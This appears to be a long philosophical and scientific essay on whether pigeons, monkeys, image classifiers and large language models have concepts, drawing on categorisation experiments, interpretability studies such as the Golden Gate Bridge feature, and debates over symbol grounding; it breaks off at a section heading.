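In three experiments, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, trained pigeons to pick out pictures that contained trees, bodies of water or one particular person. The pigeons did almost as well with new pictures as with those from training. Like a classifier that passes its test set, they hadn't just memorised the training pictures. Later experiments extended the result to cars, chairs and the cartoon character Charlie Brown, none of which pigeons could have evolved to recognise.

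The word "concepts" in the title was controversial. *Avian Visual Cognition* argues that "category learning" would be a better name, and reserves "abstract concept" for a rule that applies to new things whatever they look like. One example is "these two are the same", which can be true of two cats or two teapots. Pigeons learn this rule with great difficulty, and some researchers doubt that they learn it at all. In *Levels of stimulus control* (1990), Herrnstein later ranked concepts above open-ended categorisation, which is the ability to sort new examples, and below abstract relations.

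CNNs have had similar trouble with relations. Yan and Zhou (2017), in *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, trained one to recognise whether a picture was symmetrical, then altered the training pictures just enough to reverse the right answer, for example by erasing part of one side. People often worked out the rule from a few dozen examples and then made almost no mistakes. The CNN needed far more examples and still made obvious errors. The result shows the same difference between sorting by appearance and grasping a rule that concerned the pigeon researchers, but it comes from a single 2017 design and doesn't settle what newer networks can do.

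### Neurons that follow the boundary

Researchers have studied the brains of monkeys that sort cats from dogs. In *Categorical Representation of Visual Stimuli in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001) blended computer images of three kinds of cat, including a cheetah, with images of three breeds of dog. They varied the proportions and counted any image that was more than half cat as a cat. Two monkeys with no experience of cats or dogs saw one image, waited, then saw another. They had to release a lever if both images belonged to the same category. They were right about 90% of the time, even when the first image was 60% cat and 40% dog.

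The researchers recorded from 395 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for many kinds of visually guided behaviour. Of the 253 that responded during the task, 82 were more active overall for one category than for the other. One neuron, for example, responded about equally to a pure dog and to a 60% dog, but much less to a 40% dog. Across all the neurons that distinguished between images, activity differed more between images from different categories than between images from the same category, by 30% while the image was visible and 49% during the wait.

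In a second experiment, Freedman and colleagues retrained one monkey on the same images with three new categories, each built around one cat and one dog, so that the cheetah now belonged with the doberman. When they recorded from the same area again, the neurons' activity reflected the new categories and no longer the old ones. The neurons seem to have represented whichever categories the monkey currently needed. This casts doubt on MIT News' *Individual brain cells are 'tuned' to entire categories of information*, which described the first result as neurons becoming tuned to the concept of "cat".

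Under Freiesleben's two conditions for representing a concept, the evidence for the monkey's neurons is much like the evidence for many units in networks. The neurons were active for the right images, but nobody removed them to see whether the monkey could still do the task. Cromer, Roy and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of Primate Prefrontal and Premotor Cortex Neuronal Activity Visual Categorization*, note that the inferior temporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing, doesn't seem to favour category over physical appearance. So the monkey's brain, like the bird classifiers whose last layer researchers retrained, may keep a general description of what things look like and draw the category boundaries later, where training can move them.

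### Which one is the odd one out?

Adults know much more about cats than how to separate them from dogs, and some of this knowledge affects which things they consider similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one that differs most, which implies that the other two are the most alike. To get an answer from a network, researchers measure the similarity between the lists of numbers it computes for the pictures. Suppose the similarity is 0.7 for a lizard and a fern, 0.5 for the lizard and a cat, and 0.2 for the cat and the fern. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, so the network's odd one out is the cat, whereas most people would presumably choose the fern.

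Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that some networks place lizards close to plants and fruit because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of picture sets, which came from broadly different categories, required fine distinctions within one category, or tested where one category ends and the next begins. The table shows how often each network's choice matched the majority of people, before and after the researchers realigned the network. The first column of figures shows how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others. Guessing would match about 33% of the time.

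| Level | One person | Networks before | Networks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine distinctions | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Category boundaries | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

Networks trained on labels did as well as people on category boundaries, but one, a standard vision transformer, scored only 36% on broad categories. The way training measures error helps to explain the low score. If a network shown a photograph of a cat gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, its loss is the same whether the other 0.2 goes to "dog" or to "toaster". The loss therefore doesn't reward the network for representing cats as more like dogs than like toasters, although networks often do so anyway because cats and dogs look alike. Google DeepMind, where several of the researchers work, gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of models of car but misses what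 cars have in common with aeroplanes (2025).

Other kinds of training don't automatically solve the problem. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion came close to people on shape bias, but Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a finding that generators of this type match human odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers do. Two versions of Gemini, a language model that accepts images, matched those choices about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

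To realign the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one network, the teacher, to predict people's choices in an existing collection of odd-one-out judgments. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into broad clusters and to pick the odd one out in many new sets of three, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They then trained the other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments, including the uncertainty in those judgments, while keeping each network's parameters close to their original values.

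Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals and further from plants. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad categories, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

Since the networks were trained on human choices, their later agreement with people doesn't show that they would have learned these relations without that training. Tasks that the realignment did not train provide better evidence. When the networks had to classify pictures after seeing only one labelled example of each class, realignment improved the results in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a collection of pet photographs, one network's accuracy rose to 2.7 times its previous level. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify.

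This goes some way towards meeting Räz's standard, because a network that places all animals near one another partly represents the fact that cats are animals. But nearness doesn't distinguish "a cat is an animal" from "cats and other animals often look alike", and it can't adapt to the question. A person might group a cat with a tiger when thinking about zoology and with a hamster when thinking about pets. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their networks don't take context into account, and that matching people perfectly may not be desirable, because human judgments contain mistakes and vary between cultures.

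### The parity argument

According to the parity argument, the same evidence should count equally for infants, animals and machines. If sorting new pictures is enough to credit a pigeon with the concept of a tree, it is enough to credit a classifier with the concept of a cat. If it isn't enough, pigeons and three-month-old infants have not shown that they have concepts either.

The infants' category could include or exclude cats depending on which 12 photographs they had seen. People criticize classifiers for the same kind of dependence on training data, so this is a good objection to anyone who is impressed by the infants but dismisses the network as a mere pattern matcher. It doesn't work against those who already apply the stricter standard to everyone. Quinn and colleagues do this when they call the infants' categories perceptual, and Sellars went much further by denying that any babies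 or animals have concepts.

Those who want to credit infants and animals with understanding, but not classifiers, can reply that infants and animals also act on what they sort, form expectations about it and keep learning about it. A pigeon that sorts pictures of trees can also land in a tree. An infant who groups cats by their faces will later learn that cats scratch and have kittens. French and colleagues think mature concepts develop this way, as children add less obvious information to their early perceptual categories. The children in Gelman's and Keil's studies had already begun to do this, whereas the two-label classifier has no way to record a new fact about cats.

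The reply is persuasive about infants in general, but these experiments provide little support for it. A longer look at a dog shows that the infant noticed something new, but not that it expected the cats to do anything. Acting on a category can't be enough for understanding either, because the cat flap from the earlier example does that without understanding cats. The monkeys come closer, because they kept a category in mind during the wait and compared it with a second image, but they had trained extensively on exactly that task.

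Understanding a category seems to depend on being able to use it for many purposes, including some the learner was never trained for. That is close to Millikan's view of concepts, and this ability can be tested in machines as well as in children. The two-label classifier would fail such a test. The realigned networks would do a little better, since they can learn a new label from a single picture.

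## Do image classifiers have concepts or only stand-ins for them?

An image classifier can use what it has learned about cats for very few purposes, and philosophers disagree about what to call what it has learned. Some think it is a modest kind of concept. Others think it is a substitute that works only under certain conditions, or that the network merely estimates probabilities.

### How one category comes from many cats

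Buckner (2018) argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that CNNs help solve a problem for the empiricist philosophers, who held that knowledge comes from experience. People see only particular triangles, and no triangle is both right-angled and equilateral. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Berkeley and David Hume thought that people instead reason about one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But to do that, people must already know which triangles make good examples and which of their features to ignore. Hume attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

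A cat seen from the front looks very different from a cat seen from behind, and may look more like a dog seen from the front. Computer-vision researchers call differences of position, size and rotation "nuisance variables". To sort animals reliably, a system needs a measure of similarity that places the two views of the cat closer to each other than to the dog.

Buckner's name for the solution is "transformational abstraction". The network converts the picture, layer by layer, into formats in which nuisance variables matter less. Filters and pooling divide the work between them. Suppose a filter for pointed ears produces these outputs at four neighbouring positions, and pooling then keeps the larger number in each pair:

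```
                            filter output     after pooling
cat, ear at the left         9  0  0  0           9  0
same cat, one step right     0  9  0  0           9  0
dog, ear at the left         4  0  0  0           4  0
```

The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Before pooling, the first cat picture is 12.7 away from the second and 5 away from the dog. After pooling, the two cat rows are identical, and the dog is still 5 away. Pooling drops the ear's exact position and keeps the strength of the filter's response. Later layers repeat the process with combinations of features.

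Buckner describes the overall effect with an image borrowed from neuroscientists. The cat pictures and dog pictures start out tangled together, like sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each layer unfolds the sheets a little, until a simple boundary can separate them. The general representation of a cat is then a region of possibilities, not a single picture. The region covers both sitting cats and sleeping cats without itself being either, which makes sense of Locke's odd phrase.

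Solving Hume's problem requires going in the reverse direction, from the category to a suitable example. Researchers have built networks that generate images of new chairs from many angles by roughly reversing these steps. Pooling discards some information, so these networks need extra assumptions or separately trained layers to fill in the details.

The combination of filters and pooling explains how a network can ignore a cat's position, but the labels determine what else it learns to ignore. If a sofa helps to predict the label "cat", training won't teach the network to ignore it, so a network could perform transformational abstraction very well and still learn a category that depends partly on furniture. A network could also ignore too much. The CNNs that Baker and colleagues tested gave scrambled silhouettes the same labels as intact ones, as if the arrangement of the parts didn't matter,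 although the dog-head units in InceptionV1 show that a CNN can detect arrangement. Filters and pooling aren't the only way to succeed either, since vision transformers classify photographs well without this combination.

Buckner claims only that networks form "conceptualizations", a system's own ways of grouping things. He doesn't claim that they have concepts in the fullest sense, which would require objective standards of correctness and agreement between different thinkers.

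### Categories that nobody labelled

In *Throwing light on black boxes*, López-Rubio adopts the same modest notion and asks where the categories come from. People supply the label for a cat classifier. But networks trained to label whole scenes, such as dining rooms, also developed units for chairs and tables, although nobody had labelled the furniture or specified how many kinds of object there were. López-Rubio concludes that the networks formed these categories because they were useful steps towards the scene labels. The networks don't process grammar, so the categories can't depend on the structure of language.

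Image generators provide more direct evidence, because researchers can switch units on and off and see how the picture changes. In a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues, switching off the units for an object could remove it and leave a plausible background. Switching units on could add an object, but trying to put a door in the sky often produced no door. The generator had apparently learned where doors belong as well as what they look like.

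López-Rubio defines a unit's category as the set of pictures that raise its activity above a threshold. Several units usually share roughly the same category, with slightly different boundaries. A typical chair activates nearly all of them and a borderline chair only some, so the category has fuzzy edges, as many human categories do.

These experiments are good evidence that categories can emerge without anyone programming them, but weaker evidence for López-Rubio's further claim that the categories are natural, meaning present in the images and not made by people. People took the photographs and chose the scene labels, and, as Räz objected, researchers searched the units only for concepts that people had already labelled. The definition also assigns a unit to whichever category activates it most, so the unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars would count as a detector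 for only one of them.

A cat and dog classifier could therefore develop a unit that detects ears without ears being labelled in its training images, but it could develop one that detects sofas in the same way.

### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, also uses a modest standard, by which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that has some meaning and helps to explain what its owner can do. Boge's example is Alex, a parrot who could not only say "That's red" but also answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even if he had never seen them before. The philosophers Newen and Bartels explain this by crediting Alex with a small net of connected concepts. On their account, to have the concept "red", he also needs concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least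 two properties of another kind, such as shapes, that he can combine with either colour.

Boge doubts that image networks have even this much, and proposes that they develop "functional concept proxies" instead. A proxy at a company meeting can cast an absent member's vote but can't do the rest of the member's job. Similarly, something in a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if:

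- it plays the same causal role as a concept would in every task in the set, and
- it fails to do so in some task outside the set.

For a cat and dog classifier, the set might include labelling ordinary pet photographs but not working out whether a shaved cat is still a cat.

Boge's evidence comes partly from the same image generators. As researchers switched off more of the units for trees, the pictures contained fewer trees, so those units functioned partly like a concept of a tree. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures of bedrooms, and the researchers improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that a system with the concept of a bed would not connect beds with meaningless smudges, and that the generator had more likely learned correlations between patterns of pixels.

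That inference is open to doubt. The smudges show that the generator made mistakes, but not that its units for beds depended on the units for smudges. A person can have a good concept of a bed and still draw one badly. Boge also cites adversarial examples, and compares the network to a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted criminal wearing a little make-up. The comparison suits alterations that exploit a quirk of one network, but it suits other alterations less well because they change patterns that help to predict the label.

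The argument about missing connections is stronger. A two-label classifier can't draw conclusions from "cat", and training that minimises a single measure of error does little to create the connections it would need. Reused networks, such as the one Rosebrock adapted for cats and dogs, weaken this argument somewhat. But Rosebrock had to build the new classifier, which the original network could not have done.

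The definition of a proxy is also broad. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", and the cat flap would qualify for the same reason. In Boge's view, deep networks differ from these devices because they develop proxies that no engineer built in.

### The Actually Smart Hans Problem

Clever Hans gave right answers for the wrong reason. Boge worries about the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by tracking a real feature that people don't grasp. The problem arises when such a feature runs through a large and complicated body of data and is very useful for prediction. Scientists could then predict accurately without the concepts they need to explain why the predictions work.

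Boge illustrates the danger with SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues trained to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. All the information about the pendulum had to pass through three units. One came to track how strongly the motion was damped, another the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, and the third was barely active. Nobody had given SciNet these quantities. The researchers could identify them easily, but only because physicists already knew which quantities to compare the units with. In an unfamiliar field, they might have found that two units were useful for prediction without knowing what those units tracked.

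Boge thinks the problem is worse if networks have proxies rather than concepts, because a system with real concepts could help people understand what it had found. This matters little for cats, since people already know what a cat is. But the faint patterns that let a network learn to recognise cats from mislabelled photographs might be a small example of a finding that people don't understand, unless the patterns are artefacts.

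### Understanding in pieces

Freeborn sets the word "concept" aside and asks when a system understands a particular property of a target. He proposes four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to parts of the target.
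- The system can use the model to work out, at least approximately, facts about the property.

For a cat and dog classifier, the links include the camera that turns light into pixels and the rule that selects the label with the highest score. Freeborn counts these links as part of the system, so any understanding belongs to the whole system and not to the network alone. The conditions don't require language or consciousness. A child who can sort unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs plausibly understands something about cats, even if the child can't explain it.

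One of Freeborn's examples shows the difference between memorising and tracking. He trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 110 and 5, the sum is 115 and the answer is 2. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but kept failing on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to almost 100%, a change researchers call "grokking".

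To find out what had changed, Freeborn treated the network's scores for all the pairs as a surface and broke it down into waves of different frequencies. The surface was concentrated in a few frequencies, as one would expect if the scores depended on the sum of the two numbers. A separate record of every pair would tend to spread it across many. The network had learned a rule that matched the structure of the arithmetic. Training had included a penalty on large parameters, which favours simpler solutions. Earlier work found that networks without this penalty never get past memorising.

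No comparably simple rule separates cats from dogs, and Freeborn thinks that networks usually end up with something messier. According to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, deep networks often gain real understanding, but in fragments. He describes five kinds of fragmentation, and experiments on image classifiers provide likely examples of most of them:

- **Unnatural variables.** The network's internal features don't match the natural divisions of the subject. One unit in InceptionV1 seems to respond only to whiskers that point left.
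- **Few general principles.** The network relies on many local rules that don't follow from anything deeper.
- **Sudden breaks.** A small change can move a picture from the territory of one rule to that of another, which may be what happens in some adversarial examples.
- **Reliance on proxies.** Some rules follow things that merely accompany the label, such as the sofa. (These are not proxies in Boge's sense.)
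- **Mixed storage.** The network spreads one factor over many units and mixes it with others, as in superposition.

Freeborn argues that such patchworks are common because gradient descent finds them easily. Once a patchwork makes the loss low enough, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with something more unified.

The hypothesis fits the evidence about image classifiers well, but Freeborn's own four cases are small and tidy, and none involves photographs. A system passes his test for memorisation if its answers stay roughly the same when someone changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the background. But Freeborn accepts that what should matter depends on people's interests, so the test doesn't settle which changes to count. Fragmentation doesn't clearly separate networks from people either, because, as he points out, much human understanding, such as knowing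 how to catch a ball, is probably piecemeal too.

### Does a classifier only estimate probabilities?

On a more dismissive view, none of these accounts is needed, because a classifier estimates the probability that the animal is a cat given the pixels, and there is nothing else to explain.

As a description of what training rewards, this is right. Suppose that a share *q* of the photographs that look a certain way show cats, and that the network gives each of them a probability *p* of being a cat. Its average loss is

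```
−q · ln p  −  (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)
```

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, so −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = *q*. If 82% of the photographs show cats, an output of 0.82 gives an average loss of 0.47, while an output of 0.95 gives 0.58. Training therefore pushes the network's output towards the true proportion.

Boge and Freeborn both accept that networks are fitted functions, but neither thinks this settles what the networks can do. Boge compares calling a network a fitted function to calling a human body a very complicated molecule, which may be true as biochemistry but leaves out the abilities that the complexity makes possible.

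The dismissive view describes a network's objective but not how the network achieves it. A network can't estimate the probability by counting cats among identical photographs, because there are 256^3072 possible colour images even at 32 by 32 pixels, a number about 7,400 digits long. It has to treat some different pictures as alike, and whether it has a concept or only a stand-in depends on which ones. The network that learned addition gave correct answers for the training pairs both when it had memorised them and when it had found the rule. It would have been true both times to say that it estimated the probability of each answer, so that description doesn't distinguish memorising the answers from finding the rule.

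This reply shows that a classifier could understand something, but not that it does, since relying on sofas is also a way to estimate the probability. The dismissive view is also right that such estimates are about which things occur together. In the earlier example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, 90% of the animals indoors were cats. Carrying all the dogs inside would lower that figure to 50% without changing what any of the animals are. Freeborn says that causal understanding would require a model to support predictions about interventions like this one, and he leaves this stronger form for later work.

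### One classifier, five verdicts

Suppose a CNN trained on pet-adoption photographs labels 98.9% of new photographs correctly. It recognises cats in many positions and has units that respond to ears and snouts, but it makes more mistakes when the backgrounds change. The accounts describe this network as follows.

| Account | What the classifier has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Buckner | Its own general category of cats, formed from examples | A concept with shared, objective standards |
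| López-Rubio | Visual categories, including some that nobody labelled | The body of knowledge that makes up a human concept |
| Boge | A proxy that does a concept's work on ordinary pet photographs | Meaningful connections to other concepts |
| Freeborn | A partial, fragmented understanding of how cats and dogs differ in photographs | A unified model that still works when conditions change |
| Dismissive view | Estimates of how probable each label is | Nothing that needs explaining |

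None of these accounts gives a reason to think that the classifier knows that cats are animals, grow old or have kittens. Its training never depended on such facts. Training may even make it harder for the classifier to learn about aging, because kittens and elderly cats get the same label, so it has to ignore the difference between them.

The disagreement between Buckner and Boge is partly about words, since a "conceptualization" doesn't need the connections that Boge finds missing. But they also interpret the networks' mistakes differently. Buckner, who is interested in CNNs as models of how mammals see, thinks adversarial images may be too unnatural to matter for that purpose. Boge thinks these images reveal what the network relies on even when it is right.

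Freeborn and Boge would also judge an improved classifier differently. If engineers made it reliable on any background and against any small alteration, Freeborn would have reason to credit it with more understanding. Boge would presumably say that it had a better proxy, because "cat" would still be connected to nothing except "dog". He does expect the idea that networks have concepts to become easier to defend as they begin to combine several kinds of input.

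## What changes when the system has read about cats?

A photograph classifier gets all its information about cats from pictures, and it has no way to represent the fact that they hunt mice. A language model trained only on text can produce pages on what cats eat and how long they live. Each system seems to have the half of the concept that the other lacks.

A large language model (LLM) works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates how probable every possible next token is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next in a text more probable. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) connect this with an old idea in linguistics, that a word's contexts reveal its meaning. "Cat" and "kitten" appear in similar sentences, so training gives them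 similar vectors.

### Drawing conclusions from "it's a cat"

Brandom's parrot had no concept of red because it inferred nothing from its squawk. Current chatbots don't have this problem. If a user asks whether a Siamese has a backbone, a chatbot will say yes, because a Siamese is a cat, cats are mammals and mammals have backbones. It can also allow for exceptions, such as Manx cats that have no tail. And it can combine "cat" with "hungry", "asleep" or even "prime number", so it meets Evans's Generality Constraint, at least for sentences.

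Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, find this part the least surprising, since language models learn connections between words. It is harder to tell whether the model infers that a Siamese has a backbone or has only stored the answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a "deflationary" view, on which an LLM does little more than count. On this view, it records how often "dog" and "cat" each follow "The best pet is a", and does the same for countless other phrases. An LLM would then be like a much bigger version of the LOOK-UP program for falling objects.

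Efficiency is a reason to expect more than that. Suppose a model needs to get 40 properties right for each of 50 breeds of cat. Storing every combination separately takes 2,000 associations. Storing "is a cat" for each breed and "cats have this" for each property takes only 90, plus a way to combine them. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument about prediction in general. People can describe any situation in a vast number of ways, so a network with limited parameters will often predict text better by representing the situation than by memorising descriptions of it. But training doesn't always find the more efficient solution.

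Experiments that edit a model provide more direct evidence. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes how Meng and colleagues found where a model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the city to Berlin. The model then also wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If it had memorised each answer separately, changing one would not have changed the others, so it had apparently stored the fact in a form that several answers depended on.

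Budding calls this tacit knowledge, the philosopher Martin Davies's term for a state between merely conforming to a rule and storing the rule explicitly. A classifier that correctly sorts cats from dogs conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but it may conform equally well to "slitted pupils mean cat". Tacit knowledge of a rule requires an internal structure that matches the rule and causes the answers. Budding considers the evidence that some LLMs have such structures convincing but preliminary. By this standard, a model would tacitly know that cats are mammals if altering a single structure changed its answers about their backbones, milk and warm blood together. The Eiffel Tower experiment tested knowledge of a particular object, not a category, so it is only indirect evidence that a model could know this about cats.

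### The octopus and the coconut

Even if a system drew every inference correctly, its words might not refer to anything. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines each unknown word with other unknown words, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for.

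In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering the messages. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a language model has likewise never connected any of its words with what they refer to.

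They also thought the octopus would eventually get caught, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that current LLMs often give plausible answers to such questions, so in their version the castaways might never notice the octopus. The philosophical question remains even without this practical test, because a reply can be useful to its reader without meaning anything to the octopus.

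Mandelkern and Linzen answer that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has read only one short article about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has still made a false claim about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone.

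Luke's beliefs can't explain the difference, because the only person who fits them is Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute it to Luke's community, whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They also cite Hilary Putnam's example of people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person calls an elm a beech, the statement is false, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches. The words in an LLM's training data have the same kind of history. People wrote "cat" because there were cats, and the word may keep its reference when the model outputs it.

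This depends on whether a language model belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Saul Kripke, a speaker can borrow a word's reference only by intending to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that such an intention may be necessary, but they warn against asking more of a machine than of a child, who uses words successfully without any clear idea of a speech community. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only by text on a screen. If Izzy learns to chat normally, most people would presumably accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber.

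Izzy has a mind, though, so a sceptic can accept that he has the intention and still deny that the model does. If the argument succeeds, it removes one obstacle for language models, which is that they have never met a cat. But reference can't be a sign of much understanding, since Luke can refer to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him.

### How training might give an internal state a meaning

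Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the connection inside the model instead of in the community. They ask whether a vector can be about cats, and propose two conditions drawn from theories of how brain states represent things. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, meaning that evolution or learning kept it for that reason. In this sense, a heart's function is to pump blood, since that is why animals still have hearts.

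The second condition makes mistakes possible. If a state has the function of indicating cats, it is in error when a fox triggers it. Smoke can't be wrong about fire because it doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

An LLM meets the first condition indirectly, through the people who saw cats and wrote about them. Many human thoughts also depend on what other people have observed and passed on. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it.

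The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token looks like a task about text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common version, people rank several answers to the same question, partly by whether the answers are true. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the chatbot so that this network scores its answers highly. The answer "cats can taste sugar" is false because of a fact about cats, so this training favours internal states that carry information about cats.

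The weak point is that the rankings come from human raters. If most raters believed that adult cats should drink milk, training would favour that answer. In response to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state can have the function of tracking the truth even if it sometimes fails. But someone could still say that the state acquired the function of tracking what the raters believe, which differs from the truth whenever they are wrong.

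Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT is a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without any information about the rules or the board. Researchers found directions in its activity that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When the researchers changed the recorded owner of a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a game has strict rules that ordinary writing lacks, so they expect this to happen only in limited areas.

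Coelho Mollo and Millière's account makes a network's history essential to whether its states represent anything. If a computer filled a network with random parameters that happened to match those of a trained chatbot, the copy would produce the same sentences about cats, but on their view none of its states would represent anything. They don't claim that a grounded state amounts to understanding. A reader of their later summary on the Brains Blog objected that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour. That would be a serious objection to a theory of understanding, but a theory of representation can probably accept that the controller's states represent something.

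### Does thought require senses?

Another argument against language models is that thinking requires senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out the argument: language models have no senses, and genuine thought requires having had them at some point, so language models don't think. Aquinas and Hume held something like the second premise about human beings, though Aquinas thought angels could think without senses.

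Chalmers challenges the second premise by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two, then prove that there are infinitely many primes. This doesn't seem contradictory, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden reason why it isn't. One such reason would be that all concepts consist partly of sensory material. That is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and evidence about how people think of numbers wouldn't rule out a machine that thought of them differently.

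A pure thinker would have no concept of a cat, because it has no connection to cats. Chalmers therefore considers a "pure thinker/talker", which also has language. If it received enough sentences about Barack Obama, it could think about him, as people do about someone they know only from newspapers. By the same reasoning, it could think about cats, but it could only partly grasp what "ginger" means as a colour or how a purring cat feels on one's lap.

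Chalmers doesn't conclude that LLMs think, because his argument doesn't address other objections. The argument also infers what is possible from what people can conceive, a step many philosophers distrust. If the argument works, a text-only model's understanding of cats would have gaps in particular places, which researchers can look for.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to general principles

The arguments about grounding say little about how an LLM organises what it has learned. Beckmann and Queloz, who elsewhere connected understanding with trust, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers, each of which builds on the one before:

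- **Conceptual understanding.** The model has a single internal feature that unites many descriptions or appearances of one thing. For cats, it would connect "tabby", "Katze" and "the animal that ignored me all morning".
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a link between Michael Jordan and basketball. A link between cats and mice would be another.
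- **Principled understanding.** The model has a compact mechanism that produces many facts, instead of storing each one. The network that stopped memorising sums and found a rule for them is an example.

Their main test case for conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an LLM that also accepts images. Templeton and colleagues found the feature in 2024 using a sparse autoencoder, the method that rewrites a network's activity as a sum of directions. They checked the feature in three ways.

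The researchers first tested the feature's sensitivity, meaning whether it is active when the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. It responded to the bridge's name, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would pass this test too, so they also tested its specificity. They found that it responded most strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge, though similar bridges and other San Francisco sights could activate it weakly.

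Finally, they tested what the feature caused by fixing its activity at ten times its normal maximum. The model then kept returning to the bridge, whatever the topic. When asked about its physical form, it normally answered that it had none, but with the feature amplified it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

By Freiesleben's conditions for representing a concept, this is better evidence than anything researchers have found for cats in image classifiers. The feature is active for the bridge in both text and images, and it affects the output. It is also narrower than the CLIP unit that responded equally to spiders and Spider-Man. But Freiesleben asked what happens when the part is removed, and this experiment amplified it far beyond its usual range. Amplifying a feature that much can change the output without showing what the feature does at normal levels. To show that the model needs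 the feature, researchers would have to switch it off and find that the model then got only questions about the bridge wrong.

Templeton and colleagues found millions of other features. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A wormhole has little in common with a ferry except that both take travellers somewhere, so word counts alone seem a poor explanation of such a feature. In other work, a feature for eyes responded to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw an eye.

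There is less evidence that LLMs understand cats at the higher tiers. Othello-GPT's record of the board fits the description of state-of-the-world understanding, and so does the relocated Eiffel Tower. The best examples of principled understanding come from arithmetic. A principle for cats might be that any breed inherits the properties of its species unless something overrides them, but none of these experiments shows an LLM using a single mechanism to apply it. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that a model with higher-tier understanding can still use crude shortcuts as well, so finding a good mechanism for one question doesn't show that the model uses it for the next.

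### What reading leaves out

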